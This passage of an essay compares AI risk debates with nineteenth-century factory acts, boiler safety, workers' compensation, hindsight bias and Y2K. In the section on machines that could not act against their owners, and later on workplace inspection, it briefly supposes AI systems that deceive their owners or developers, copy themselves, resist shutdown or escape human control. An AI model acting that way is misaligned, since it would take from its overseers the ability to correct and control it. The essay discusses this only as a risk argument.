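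A year later, Leo XIV added weapons to the comparison. On 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, he signed *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on AI. In *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he recalled the factory workers, uprooted families and new forms of poverty that Leo XIII had seen, and said today's transformation was of similar magnitude, "with perhaps even greater consequences". He then spoke of autonomous weapons that people can hardly control and, immediately afterwards, biased algorithms that shut people out of healthcare and jobs. He also thanked a "Mr Olah" for accepting his invitation. According to Wikipedia's *Magnifica Humanitas*, this was Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic.

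The pope therefore joins the two causes, at least in part. He doesn't rank job loss below weapons or treat either as a distraction from the other. But his address doesn't mention extinction or an AI that pursues goals of its own. He wants AI "disarmed", by which he means freed from ways of thinking that make it a tool of domination, exclusion and death. The danger he describes comes mostly from people who use AI against others, which is closer to Whittaker's fear than to Bostrom's.

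He uses factory workers to illustrate the danger of exclusion, but when he calls for disarmament his analogy is nuclear weapons, which the Church has long wanted governments to give up. A textile mill could ruin the families around it without threatening humanity as a whole. The Industrial Revolution offers few examples of a danger on that scale, so someone who wants to use history to argue for both causes may need both comparisons.

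Few of the differences between 1891 and 2026 weaken Pope Leo XIV's conclusion. He doesn't predict what will happen to wages or claim to have technical answers. He argues that people without power should have a say in decisions that could harm them, and that argument would hold whether AI spreads quickly or slowly. The precedent's timing is less encouraging, because *Rerum Novarum* appeared 71 years after weavers' pay had fallen below half its 1806 level, too late to help any of them. Leo XIV has spoken at a much earlier stage of AI, although an encyclical can't compel a government or a company to act.

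### Machines that could not act against their owners

The main objection from safety advocates, which applies to every version of the comparison, is that people survived their terrible mistakes with industrial machinery and could correct them, but might not survive an AI system escaping human control. Factory inspectors and safer boilers came after deaths had shown the need for them. A steam engine could injure the person working it, but it couldn't deceive its owner, copy itself or resist being switched off. Industrial change was also gradual enough that someone born in 1740 could adapt to much of it.

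This difference does the most damage to the optimists' argument. The good outcome they cite depended on decades of correction, so it gives little reassurance about a mistake that nobody could correct. The difference also weakens the argument from 1780, because a permanent loss of control would meet two of Garfinkel's conditions for leverage by being both lasting and plainly bad. The remaining question is whether people can do anything now to make it less likely, and the Industrial Revolution offers no evidence either way.

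Safety advocates still have to show that AI could escape human control. The fact that steam engines couldn't shows only that the Industrial Revolution is an incomplete precedent. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will stay under human control, that history becomes a much better guide. The weavers' case for early protection holds either way, because power looms ruined them while under human control.

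Industrial machines also couldn't run without people, a limitation that matters more to workers. Mill owners needed spinners, mechanics and clerks, and later the railways needed drivers and signalmen. This gave workers something to withhold in a strike, and it created much of the new work that eventually raised wages. Ricardo wrote in an 1821 letter that if machines could do all the work that people did, "there would be no demand for labor". The economist Anton Korinek told Knowable Magazine that an AI able to perform any cognitive task might leave few economic roles that only people could fill. Wages might then fall and, unlike those of Victorian factory workers, not recover. For workers, AI's differences from the steam engine may therefore be more alarming than its similarities.

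## Machine safety and labour reform in the nineteenth century

Machines in nineteenth-century mills injured people as well as replacing them. A belt or a turning shaft could catch a sleeve and drag in the wearer. Some people worked to make the machines safer, while others campaigned for shorter hours, better pay and an end to child labour. Comparisons between AI and the Industrial Revolution mostly deal with wages and lost trades. They overlook whether work on machine safety took attention or resources from labour reform, which is a closer parallel to the distraction argument.

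### Hours first, then fences

The Factory Act of 1833, which limited children's working hours, gave Britain its first factory inspectors. It banned children under nine from working in most textile mills. It limited those aged nine to thirteen to eight hours' work a day, required at least two hours' schooling, and gave government inspectors the right to enter any factory, according to EBSCO's *Factory Act*. The government appointed four inspectors, according to the Society for One-Place Studies.

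While checking working hours, the inspectors learned how often machinery maimed people. In 1840 they told a parliamentary committee that the usual dress of women and girls made them especially likely to be caught in the machines (Hutchins and Harrison, *A History of Factory Legislation*, 1911). The committee's recommendations went into the Factory Act of 1844, which was in effect Britain's first health and safety act, according to UK Parliament's *Later factory legislation*.

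The 1844 Act required mill owners to fence fly-wheels, hoists and the shafts that carried power from the engine to the machines. It also banned children, young people and women from cleaning machinery while it was moving. The same Act cut children's working day to six and a half hours and gave women the 12-hour limit that already applied to young people. (In return, mills could now employ children from the age of eight.)

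Hutchins and Harrison think the question of fencing machinery probably helped bring women's working conditions to the government's attention. If so, evidence about accidents helped win shorter hours. Such evidence also supported the case against child labour. Spartacus Educational's *Factory Accidents* quotes a witness who visited a school attended by 106 factory children and found that machinery had injured 47 of them.

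Some precautions were very cheap. The Victorian Web quotes an 1841 account by William Dodd, a factory worker whose sister lost her thumb in a set of exposed wheels. Boxing them in would have cost a couple of shillings. A week later a man lost two fingers in the same wheels, which the owner still hadn't covered. At that price, employers could guard a machine and still pay people properly.

### The inspectors' time

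Inspectors were scarce, and working hours were difficult to police. For years a mill could schedule a young person's legal hours at any time between 5.30 in the morning and 8.30 at night, so an inspector who found a girl at her machine in the evening couldn't easily tell whether she had worked too long. Inspectors also had to check that children were getting their schooling. Leonard Horner, who covered much of Lancashire, once found a factory school in a coal-hole, where the stoker listened to the children's lessons when he wasn't feeding the engine fire.

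The inspectors took nine years to fully enforce the rule on fencing shafts. This delay is consistent with overworked inspectors putting limits on working hours first, and so is its timing. Acts of 1850 and 1853 gave women, young people and children a fixed working day, which made long hours easier to detect. In January 1854 the inspectors announced that they would require fences around every shaft.

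But there are other explanations for the delay. Shafts more than seven feet above the floor were dangerous because people climbed up to oil them or to whitewash the ceiling, but mill owners had insisted from the start that they were harmless. The inspectors changed their policy after Lord Palmerston, the home secretary, told them that their failure to enforce the law had caused many of the accidents. A year-by-year count of prosecutions for each offence would be a better test of whether the inspectors were choosing between enforcing the law on hours and the law on fencing. They probably were if prosecutions over hours fell when those over fencing rose, and owners hadn't started to obey the law on hours.

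An inspector could check both working hours and machine fencing on a single visit. Some owners stole a few minutes at the start and end of each shift and meal break, which could add up to an extra month's work a year. They posted a lookout, and when an inspector approached they stopped the engine and sent everyone out. They couldn't hide an unfenced overhead shaft as quickly, so an inspector who arrived too late to prove illegal overtime could still see it.

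Later inspectors continued to combine machine safety with labour reform. *Women in the Factory*, a history of the women inspectors appointed from 1893, lists accidents, industrial poisoning and unventilated rooms among the dangers they fought. There were two women inspectors at first and thirty by 1921.

### The manufacturers' revolt

The order to fence every shaft lasted only weeks. In March 1854 a deputation of factory owners persuaded Palmerston to suspend it, and the inspectors issued a vaguer one. The owners took few precautions, and accidents didn't fall. *Fencing with Humanity*, an article in Charles Dickens's magazine *Household Words*, reported more than 2,000 factory accidents in half a year, in which machinery killed 21 people. The magazine was campaigning for fencing, but it took its figures from the inspectors.

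In 1855, after the inspectors tightened the rule again, the owners formed a National Association of Factory Occupiers, which Dickens called the "Association for the Mangling of Operatives". Its founding meeting set the subscription at a shilling for each horsepower a member owned. The association's rules forbade it to seek longer hours for women and children or to abolish inspection, but some of its speakers wanted to repeal or completely rewrite the Factory Act. The association once asked the home secretary to dismiss Horner.

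This alarmed the Short Time Committees, the workers' groups that had campaigned for a ten-hour day. The *Halifax Guardian* warned that the ten-hours men must prepare for another campaign, because the dispute over fencing might prove fatal to the whole Act. The safety rule endangered labour reform by giving employers a reason to organise, not by distracting reform's supporters. Once organised, employers might go on to attack the limits on hours.

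In 1856 Parliament weakened the safety rule but kept the limits on hours. It restricted the duty to fence shafts and gearing to the parts that women, young people and children were likely to touch. If an inspector wanted any other part fenced, the owner could demand arbitration by someone skilled in building machinery. The inspectors distrusted these arbitrators, who often did business with mill owners, and stopped issuing notices that would lead to arbitration. Over the next ten years, Parliament began to extend the Factory Acts to other industries. Martin, in *Leonard Horner*, credits the first inspectors with laying the foundation for these extensions.

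The dispute over fencing shafts may have helped defeat another labour reform, though that reform had met opposition before the dispute began. In March 1855 the MP J. M. Cobbett asked permission to introduce a bill to restrict the hours when mills could run their engines, which would have shortened men's days too. He lost by eight votes, a margin small enough that the dispute might have made the difference, and the Short Time Committees turned to other matters. But he had also failed with a similar bill in 1853, and opponents in 1855 repeated the objection made then, that Parliament didn't regulate the work of grown men.

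Other labour causes did more to weaken the campaign for shorter hours, because they drew on the same reformers' limited energy. In late 1833 the factory owner Robert Owen and the MP John Fielden started a rival movement for an eight-hour day at twelve hours' pay. When it collapsed in 1834, much of the ten-hours agitation collapsed too, according to *Factory reform in the 1840s* (2011). Richard Oastler, the best-known leader of the ten-hours movement, then spent more and more of his time fighting the new Poor Law, which made many people enter a workhouse to get relief.

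### Boilers without a labour movement

Organised labour contributed almost nothing to efforts to make steam boilers safer until late in the nineteenth century. In *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, Bartrip finds no evidence of trade-union interest until the mid-1870s. He suggests that no single union felt responsible for boilers because they burst in every kind of industry.

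Eighteenth-century boilers rarely ran at more than 10 pounds per square inch, so they seldom exploded. From the early 1800s, engineers used pressures above 30. Some attendants put bricks on the safety valve to raise the pressure further, and one factory inspector knew of a 12-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers. Explosions on land killed at least 209 people in the 1840s, 486 in the 1850s and 710 in the 1860s. The factory inspectors had no power to intervene, because the Factory Acts didn't cover boilers.

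Engineers and insurers set up private boiler inspection. In 1855 the engineer Sir William Fairbairn helped to found an association in Manchester that inspected its members' boilers for a fee. He wanted both to prevent explosions and to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". From 1859 insurance companies offered inspection together with a policy. The boilers they inspected had a good safety record, though careful owners were probably the most likely to sign up. In 1870 fewer than 20,000 of the country's 100,000 to 200,000 boilers had independent inspection. If an inspector found a dangerous boiler, his company could refuse to insure it but couldn't shut it down.

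The same companies lobbied MPs when a bill for government inspection came before Parliament in 1869, and the bill's sponsors withdrew it. A select committee then rejected compulsory inspection. Its chairman was on the committee of Fairbairn's association, and no union official gave evidence. Parliament passed a Boiler Explosions Act in 1882, but it only required owners to report explosions so that the Board of Trade could investigate them.

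Boilers and mill machinery killed similar numbers of people in the mid-1850s, yet Parliament treated them very differently:

| | Mill machinery | Factory boilers |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year, mid-1850s | About 42 | About 49 |
| Government inspectors | From 1833 | None |
| First national safety law | 1844 | 1882 |
| What the law required | Fences | Reports of explosions |

(The first figure doubles the half-year count in *Household Words*, and the second is an average for the decade, including explosions outside factories.)

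Boilers got their safety law 38 years later than mill machinery did, and it was weaker. If labour reform had been holding machine safety back, we might expect boilers to have got theirs sooner. Mill machinery benefited from an existing labour law, whose inspectors saw the injuries and could propose a remedy. Other differences could also help explain the gap. Textile mills were concentrated in a few districts while boilers were everywhere, and Bartrip thinks private boiler inspectors almost certainly delayed government action by offering an alternative to it.

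Boiler deaths fell from about 71 a year in the 1860s to about 31 a year in 1882–85, even as the use of steam grew. Much of the drop came before the 1882 Act. Bartrip's possible explanations include stronger steel, better riveting, private inspection, medical improvements, greater care by managers and workers, and a change in compensation law, but he can't say how much each contributed.

When the unions did take up boiler safety, they treated it partly as a question of skill. From 1875 the Trades Union Congress (TUC) repeatedly demanded that the government examine and certify boiler attendants. It claimed that employers opposed this because certified men would cost more, and that insurers feared selling fewer policies. Certification could make attendants both safer and better paid.

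Engineers' time was limited too, but labour reformers had little need for it. *Edward Bindon Marten* (Jordan, 2022) describes an engineer who worked on both boiler safety and sanitation. If he had been short of time, his work on boilers would have competed with his work on sanitation, not with labour reform.

### Making injuries expensive

For much of the century, an employer whose machine injured a worker could expect to pay very little. A boiler-maker told the select committee that nobody seemed to suffer much from an explosion "except those who are hurt by the explosion". To win compensation, the worker had to prove that the employer was personally at fault. The claim could still fail if a fellow worker had caused the accident, if the injured worker had been careless, or if the court decided that he had accepted the risk by taking the job.

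British unions pressed for a change in the law, and the Employers' Liability Act of 1880 made it easier to hold employers responsible for workers' injuries. This helps to explain why two trade-unionist MPs promoted the weak Boiler Explosions Act two years later. The labour law made the safety law more valuable, because an injured worker could use a finding of negligence from an official inquiry under this Act to claim compensation.

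American states went further between 1911 and 1921, when 43 of them adopted workers' compensation, which made employers pay for injuries at work regardless of who was to blame. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*, report that before these laws, the family of a worker killed on the job received about half a year's earnings on average, counting the many families who got nothing. At the average wage in 1911, that was roughly $390. New Jersey's new law raised it to $1,840.

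Suppose an unguarded wheel kills one worker every ten years. The employer's expected cost rises from $39 a year to $184, so a guard costing $100 a year now pays for itself. The employer has this incentive only if it bears the cost of the deaths, either directly or through an insurer that charges dangerous factories more, as insurers did to some extent.

The effect of compensation laws on deaths varied by industry. One study of 26 states between 1900 and 1940 found that the laws reduced deaths from machinery. Another economist reanalysed the data with more controls, and in some versions of the analysis the effect was smaller and could have been due to chance. In coal mining, the laws were associated with a 28% rise in the rate of fatal accidents.

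Fishback and Kantor attribute the difference to who could prevent accidents most cheaply. A factory owner could put a guard on a blade, and a foreman could check on sixty people in a couple of hours. Visiting sixty miners took all day because they worked in scattered underground rooms, and the roof might fall at any time between visits. Miners were paid by the ton, so stopping to prop up the roof cost them money. Once they could count on compensation, some apparently took more risks, and mine owners found it cheaper to pay for the injuries than to hire enough supervisors.

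In the three dangerous industries that Fishback and Kantor studied, employers also recovered part of the expense by paying non-union workers less, though they had less success with union members. This is the clearest trade-off between pay and protection from accidents in any of these cases. Fishback and Kantor still think workers gained overall, because few had been able to buy as much accident insurance as they wanted.

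In the Canadian province of Ontario, early factory inspection did little good. A law of 1884 set safety standards, but the few inspectors avoided confronting employers, unions were too weak to demand enforcement, and the death rate rose after 1900. Silvestre argues in *Improving Workplace Safety in the Ontario Manufacturing Industry, 1914–1939* that a 1914 compensation law made factories safer by charging employers for injuries and letting them set up safety associations with their own inspectors. Deaths began to fall after 1918. Recessions explain some of the decline, but Silvestre concludes that economic and technical changes can't explain all of it.

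Inspection seems to have worked better in parts of the United States. According to Brewminate, labour groups led the early demand for state factory laws, the first of which Massachusetts passed in 1877. Most states preferred persuasion to fines, but the US Department of Labor's *Inspection, Enforcement, Compliance* concludes that enforcement had a significant effect on safety.

### Frequent accidents and a first catastrophe

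In the mills, machine safety and labour reform helped each other largely because they protected the same people. A girl who worked twelve hours beside an unfenced shaft needed both a shorter day and a fence, and one inspector could check both. The same is true of some uses of AI. An inspector who visits a warehouse could check whether its robots injure people and whether its scheduling software denies them breaks, but could not learn there whether an AI company's newest model could deceive its developers. The Factory Acts are therefore good evidence that labour reform and work on AI's dangers in the workplace can help each other, but much weaker evidence that the same holds for work on existential risk.

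The history of compensation suggests that the effect of making an AI company pay for accidents depends on who can prevent them. A company that can fix a fault in its own model is like a factory owner, and having to pay should encourage it to fix the fault. It is more like a mine owner when the harm depends on how thousands of customers use the model out of its sight. If those customers can pass all their losses back to the company, they have less reason to be careful.

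Compensation also relies on accidents being common and survivable. Between 1880 and 1883, British boilers killed someone about every eight days on average, so insurers could estimate the risk and engineers could examine the wreckage. Even the worst steam disasters left people alive to learn from them. The steamship *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi in 1865, killing from 1,500 to more than 1,800 people, according to *Steam boiler safety and the deadliest maritime disaster in U.S. history* (Budimir, 2025). An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to claim damages, so the company responsible would not have to fear paying them.

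A rule that applies in advance doesn't have this weakness. The 1844 Act required an owner to fence a shaft whether or not it had ever hurt anyone. But Parliament wrote that rule after learning from years of injuries in other mills which parts of the machinery were dangerous. Safety advocates who want a similar rule for the most advanced AI have to work out what it should require before the first accident.

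## How hindsight distorts the judgement of precautions

A Victorian mill owner who fenced his shafts and then had no accidents for ten years might have decided that the fences were a waste of money. If a neighbour's unfenced shaft then killed a girl, the same man might have said that anyone could have seen it coming. Both times he would have relied on knowledge that neither owner had when deciding whether to fence his shafts.

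Three errors can lead to such judgements. Hindsight bias is the tendency, once we know an outcome, to think it was more foreseeable than it was, as the mill owner did with his neighbour's accident. Outcome bias means judging a decision by how things turned out rather than by what the person making it could have known. For example, a family might blame a surgeon for recommending an operation with excellent odds because their father died. The preparedness paradox is that successful prevention makes a danger look as if it had never been serious, as the owner's own fences did.

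Outcome bias doesn't require a mistake about probability. A patient's family can know the exact odds of an operation and still blame the surgeon when it fails. The preparedness paradox can mislead even a careful person, because a precaution that works prevents the harm that would have shown it was needed.

### The war with the Gurkhas

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes some of the earliest experiments on hindsight bias. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel a short account of the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students learned nothing about how it ended. Others read an extra sentence presenting one of four possible results as the true one. All of them then estimated how likely each result had been, given the facts in the account:

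| Result | Students told no result | Students told this result |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The British won, but students who read a false result also came to think that result had been likely. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four stories. The estimated likelihood of the reported result rose every time, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

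The result also affected which facts students thought were important. Those who believed the British had won gave more weight to a sentence about British officers learning caution after early defeats than did those who believed the Gurkhas had won. In the same way, an old memo can look like a decisive warning after a disaster.

In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they had not known the result. Their estimates for the reported result were still 9.2 points higher on average than those of students who didn't know it.

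Later researchers have mostly found a smaller effect. They usually report it as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average *d* of 0.39. At that size, the average person who knows an outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't know it do.

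Two recent attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment had different results. According to *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's online index of replications, Chen and colleagues found an average *d* of 0.60 among 890 people in 2021. But *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, with a *d* of 0.12. The bias is probably real, given how many studies have found it, but we can't assume it affects every judgement about the past.

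### The Duluth drawbridge

A small shift in perceived probability can change a verdict. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995), 76 Stanford students considered a fictional case about a drawbridge in Duluth. In winter, ice or debris could jam under the bridge and make the river flood. An operator could prevent this by raising the bridge, but would cost $100,000 a year. A flood would do $1 million of damage, so hiring the operator made sense only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%.

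This follows a rule that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A defendant is negligent if they failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability.

One group of 25 students heard the evidence as a planning committee deciding whether to hire the operator. A witness testified that the river had reached dangerous levels in only five of the past 60 years and had never risen as high as the new bridge. Nineteen of the students (76%) thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the cost.

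The other students acted as jurors and heard almost the same evidence. They also learned that the city had not hired an operator and that a loose barge had jammed under the bridge in its first winter, flooding a bakery. The judge told them to consider only what the city could have known beforehand, but 57% found the city negligent. Half of all the jurors were also warned that "hindsight vision is always 20/20" and told to imagine how events might have gone differently. The warning made almost no difference, as 56% of those who heard it found the city negligent, compared with 58% of those who did not.

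Kamin and Rachlinski's figures imply that the average estimate of a flood's yearly probability was about 9% among the committee members and 13% among the jurors. The gap is only four points, but it spans the 10% threshold. A shift of this size would rarely change the verdict on a precaution that is clearly worthwhile or clearly absurd. Some students may also have chosen a verdict first and then picked a probability to fit it.

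A flood can be a good reason to revise an estimate of the risk. Suppose the city thought the yearly risk was equally likely to be 5% or 15%, which averages 10%. After a flood in the first winter, the higher figure is three times as likely as the lower one, and the average rises to 12.5%. The city should use the new estimate when it plans for the following winter, but it couldn't have used it before the flood.

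An outcome can also be evidence of carelessness. If one company's boilers burst three times in a year while its competitors' never do, an investigator should not ignore the difference. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that courts have no systematic way of deciding when to treat outcomes as evidence about the quality of a decision.

Professional training doesn't seem to remove the bias. *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* found it among judges deciding a criminal case. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concludes that warning people has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might work. In *I Knew It All Along*, however, Conklin (2022) calls one instruction to jurors promising. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that the earlier experiments that reduced the bias had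 made people give reasons why other outcomes might have happened, whereas their own jurors only had to imagine those outcomes.

### A reasonable operation that fails

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated a well-known experiment on outcome bias with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. Participants read about a 55-year-old man whose heart condition caused pain and had forced him to stop working. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. He or his doctor decided to go ahead. Half the participants read that the operation succeeded and half that it failed, and all of them rated the decision.

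The decision to operate looks sensible. Even if the five extra years apply only to patients who survive the operation, he can expect to live 13.8 more years on average with it (92% of 15), compared with 10 without it. But people rated the decision more highly when the operation succeeded, by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations depending on who had made the decision. Even among people who said outcomes should not count, the difference was 0.64 standard deviations.

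In negligence cases, the two biases can work together. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* explains that hindsight bias makes an accident seem more predictable, while outcome bias leads people to assume that whoever caused it was careless.

### After a disaster and after a quiet year

A missed precaution looks cheap after a disaster because everyone now knows which one was needed. In *Hindsight bias* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the *Challenger* explosion as an example. Fixing the shuttle's seals would have been a small job, but nobody knew in advance that the seals would fail. NASA would have had to act on every warning that looked equally serious. If there were 40 such warnings and each cost $5 million to address, preventing the disaster would have cost $200 million rather than $5 million.

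Yudkowsky's argument doesn't excuse every missed warning. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the shuttle's booster rockets, had objected specifically to launching in the cold, so this danger may have stood out. An investigator would have to find out how many other warnings seemed as serious at the time.

When a feared event doesn't happen, hindsight makes it seem to have been less likely. In 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict what would happen on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. Weeks or months later, the same people tried to remember their predictions. They recalled giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed hadn't. Someone who sincerely feared a disaster may later remember having doubted it would happen.

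Outcome bias could make a precaution look good after a year without a disaster, since everyone wanted that result. But this happens only if people believe the precaution caused the result. If they think there would have been no disaster anyway, they will see the precaution only as an expense.

### What we can learn from a quiet outcome

Suppose a threat has a 50% chance of being real. If it is real, disaster is certain without precautions and 10% likely with them. If it isn't real, there is no disaster either way. The government takes the precautions and no disaster happens. How likely is it that the threat was real?

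If 50 of 100 such threats are real, then with precautions five of the real ones cause disasters and 45 don't. The 50 false ones cause none, so 95 threats pass without disaster, and 45 of those were real. The probability that a threat was real, given that no disaster happened, is therefore 45/95, or about 47%. It was 50% at the start, so the absence of a disaster is almost no evidence about whether the threat was real.

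How much we learn depends on how well the precautions work:

| Chance that a real threat causes disaster despite precautions | Probability that the threat was real, after a quiet outcome |
|---|---|
| 100% (the precautions are useless) | 0% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 1% | 49.7% |

The better the precautions, the less a quiet outcome can reveal about the danger. But a quiet outcome doesn't show that the warning was right either, since someone selling useless charms against earthquakes can also point to a year without one. If the threat had only a 1% chance of being real beforehand, that chance would still be about 0.9% afterwards.

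The precautions cut the overall chance of disaster from 50% to 5%, so we can still say they were worth buying at any price below 45% of the damage a disaster would do. This was true before anyone knew the outcome. To find out whether the threat was real, we need cases where people faced it without the precautions.

### The year 2000 problem

The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, includes some cases of this kind. Computer memory was expensive in the 1960s, so programmers saved space by recording years with two digits. In 1999 a computer could find the age of someone born in 1950 by subtracting 50 from 99. In 2000 it would subtract 50 from 0 and get −50. Some systems would keep running, some would fill databases with errors and others would fail completely, and it was almost impossible to predict which. Organisations around the world spent hundreds of billions of dollars on checks and repairs, and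 very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

The historian Zachary Loeb complains in *New Initials, Old Issues* (2026) that people now look back on Y2K with a shrug or a laugh, when in his view it was a real problem that people fixed. The computer scientist Robert Bemer had warned in print about two-digit years as early as 1971. In 1998 President Clinton said that an unsolved Y2K problem might cause only "a rash of annoyances" but could also affect electric power. His forecast was much more modest than the apocalyptic headlines that people remember.

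Loeb doesn't compare places that prepared thoroughly with places that didn't. The Australian economist John Quiggin used such comparisons in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) and concluded that most of the money had been unproductive or at least misdirected. Some countries (Italy, Russia and South Korea are the usual examples) and many small firms had prepared far less than the big spenders and also had few serious failures.

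A lack of serious trouble in poorly prepared countries is better evidence about whether the threat was real than a lack of trouble in well-prepared ones. Suppose there was a 50% chance that unrepaired systems would cause widespread failures, and that if they did, a poorly prepared country had a 60% chance of serious trouble. If that country then has no serious trouble, the probability that the threat was real falls from 50% to about 29%.

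But poorly prepared countries weren't fully exposed to the danger. Many of them depended less on computers, and they could use software that foreign suppliers had already repaired. A small shop that did nothing may have bought its accounting program from a company that had checked it. If suppliers' repairs cut a country's chance of trouble from 60% to 20%, a New Year without trouble there lowers the probability that the danger was real only to 44%. The countries that avoided trouble also aren't independent tests, since many of them relied on the same suppliers.

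The fault did harm some people where nobody had corrected it. The *Guardian* reported in 2001 that a hospital computer in Sheffield had miscalculated the ages of pregnant women because of the date change. More than 150 of them received wrong estimates of the risk that their babies had Down's syndrome.

The danger seems to have been real, but many organisations probably spent too much on systems that would have been cheap to fix if they failed. A school could have waited until January to repair a library computer that printed the wrong date, but a power company couldn't take the same risk with its control room.

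Loeb also makes a version of the distraction argument, asking whether fear of an AI apocalypse might distract people from duller dangers, such as society's growing dependence on AI in banks, telecommunications and other infrastructure. Y2K fits this worry poorly, because the repairs went ahead despite the doomsday headlines. The headlines may have helped to secure funding for the repairs, although they also made the calm afterwards look like proof of a hoax.

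### Four false alarms out of 88

Critics of precaution often cite alarms they say came to nothing. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms for the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013). They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had regulated as a precaution and later evidence showed the regulation was unnecessary.

Only four cases met this test: the American swine flu campaign of 1976, restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on food irradiation, and the response to southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease. In most of the others, the risk was real, scientists still disagreed about it, no government had regulated it, or the regulation had replaced one risk with another.

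In the swine flu campaign, the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. Some of them developed a rare form of paralysis. The preparedness paradox can't explain the pandemic's absence, because the virus had already failed to spread in the months before vaccinations began. Hansen and Tickner add that the campaign diverted resources from other health risks, which is the kind of loss reformers fear from warnings about AI.

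Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is a poor reason to avoid precautions. Their review is a useful check on critics who treat any successful precaution as an overreaction, but its criteria make this conclusion more likely. The review excludes alarms that never led to a regulation, even if they used up years of research and public attention, which is the loss that the distraction argument is about. It also excludes cases in which scientists still disagree, and proving that something is harmless is very hard. The European Environment Agency also had an interest in the result, since its *Late Lessons* series was mainly about warnings that governments had ignored.

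The four cases are therefore closer to a minimum than a full count. They also don't show that about 5% of precautions are unnecessary, because the 88 cases came from other people's claims about false alarms, not from a random sample of precautions.

### Why prevention wins few votes

Governments have to choose precautions before anyone knows the outcome, but voters judge them afterwards. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares federal disaster spending in more than 3,000 US counties with the results of presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, allowing for lasting differences between counties and for national swings. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster, but on average did not reward it for preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage, more than $7 of it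 within a single election cycle.

They suggest several possible reasons. Relief mostly reaches people as direct payments, while preparedness tends to provide things that everyone shares, such as flood defences. Journalists cover rescues more than drainage works. The benefits of a flood defence may arrive after the politician who paid for it has left office, and voters may care less about distant benefits. Finally, nobody can see the damage that the defence prevented.

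A president with $10 million to spend on relief could give 10,000 households $1,000 each, and every household would know where the money came from. By Healy and Malhotra's estimate, spending the same amount on preparedness would prevent about $150 million of damage, but nobody could name the families whose homes it had saved from flooding. When they compete for funds, supporters of prevention therefore have to persuade politicians to help people who may never know they were helped.

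*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) disputes the idea that voters don't want disaster prevention. In its national surveys, large majorities supported more spending on prevention, even at the expense of relief or other programmes. Respondents also favoured hypothetical candidates who invested in prevention. In real referendums, prevention measures were as likely to pass as others.

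These findings don't contradict the election results, because people can want prevention and still fail to reward it if they never hear about it. Gilens and colleagues cite evidence that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. If so, politicians could win votes by publicising prevention. They also cite estimates that the federal government spends between two and fifteen times as much on relief as on prevention.

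AI safety is almost entirely prevention, so this problem should affect it badly. A union can introduce a legislator to a worker who has lost her job, but a safety group can't identify anyone its work saved from a catastrophe. Labour reform includes relief, such as unemployment benefit, but it also includes prevention. A law that stops employers from relying on faulty software to dismiss people benefits workers who will never know they would have lost their jobs. Voters' habits may therefore hold back precautions in both causes more than they favour one cause over the other. The problem is smaller for foundations, which don't need votes, although their trustees may also like to see results.

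### Judging a past precaution fairly

The following procedure uses the outcome only at the end:

1. **Fix the date of the decision.** Collect what people knew or could have found out by then, including evidence against the danger. If possible, ask someone who doesn't know the outcome to read it.
2. **Write down other ways events could have gone.** Do this before estimating any probabilities, because merely telling people to beware of hindsight doesn't seem to work.
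3. **Estimate how much harm the precaution could have been expected to prevent.** Multiply the reduction in the probability of disaster by the damage a disaster would have done. Use a range if the evidence doesn't support a single figure.
4. **Count the full cost.** Include the cost of acting on every other warning that looked equally serious, and any harm that the precaution itself was likely to do.
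5. **Ask what the precaution displaced.** Consider its opportunity cost in people and legislative time as well as money. If the money would have bought something far more valuable, the decision was a poor one even if the danger was real.
6. **Look at the outcome last.** Give most weight to places that faced the same danger without the precaution. Use what you learn to improve the next decision, and blame people only for ignoring what they could have known.

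By 1998 a power company could test for the Y2K fault by setting a spare computer's clock forward. It knew that a failure might cut off power to hospitals and that nobody could postpone the deadline. Checking its control systems was a sound decision, and would have been equally sound if the tests had found nothing. The case for replacing every office computer was much weaker, because staff could have worked around most errors for a few days. It is harder to establish whether the programmers who did Y2K work had something better to do. If their employers would otherwise have had them write new billing software, society lost little, but a hospital that postponed a new patient-record system to pay for date checks may have given up something important.

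## Were early warnings about machines well judged?

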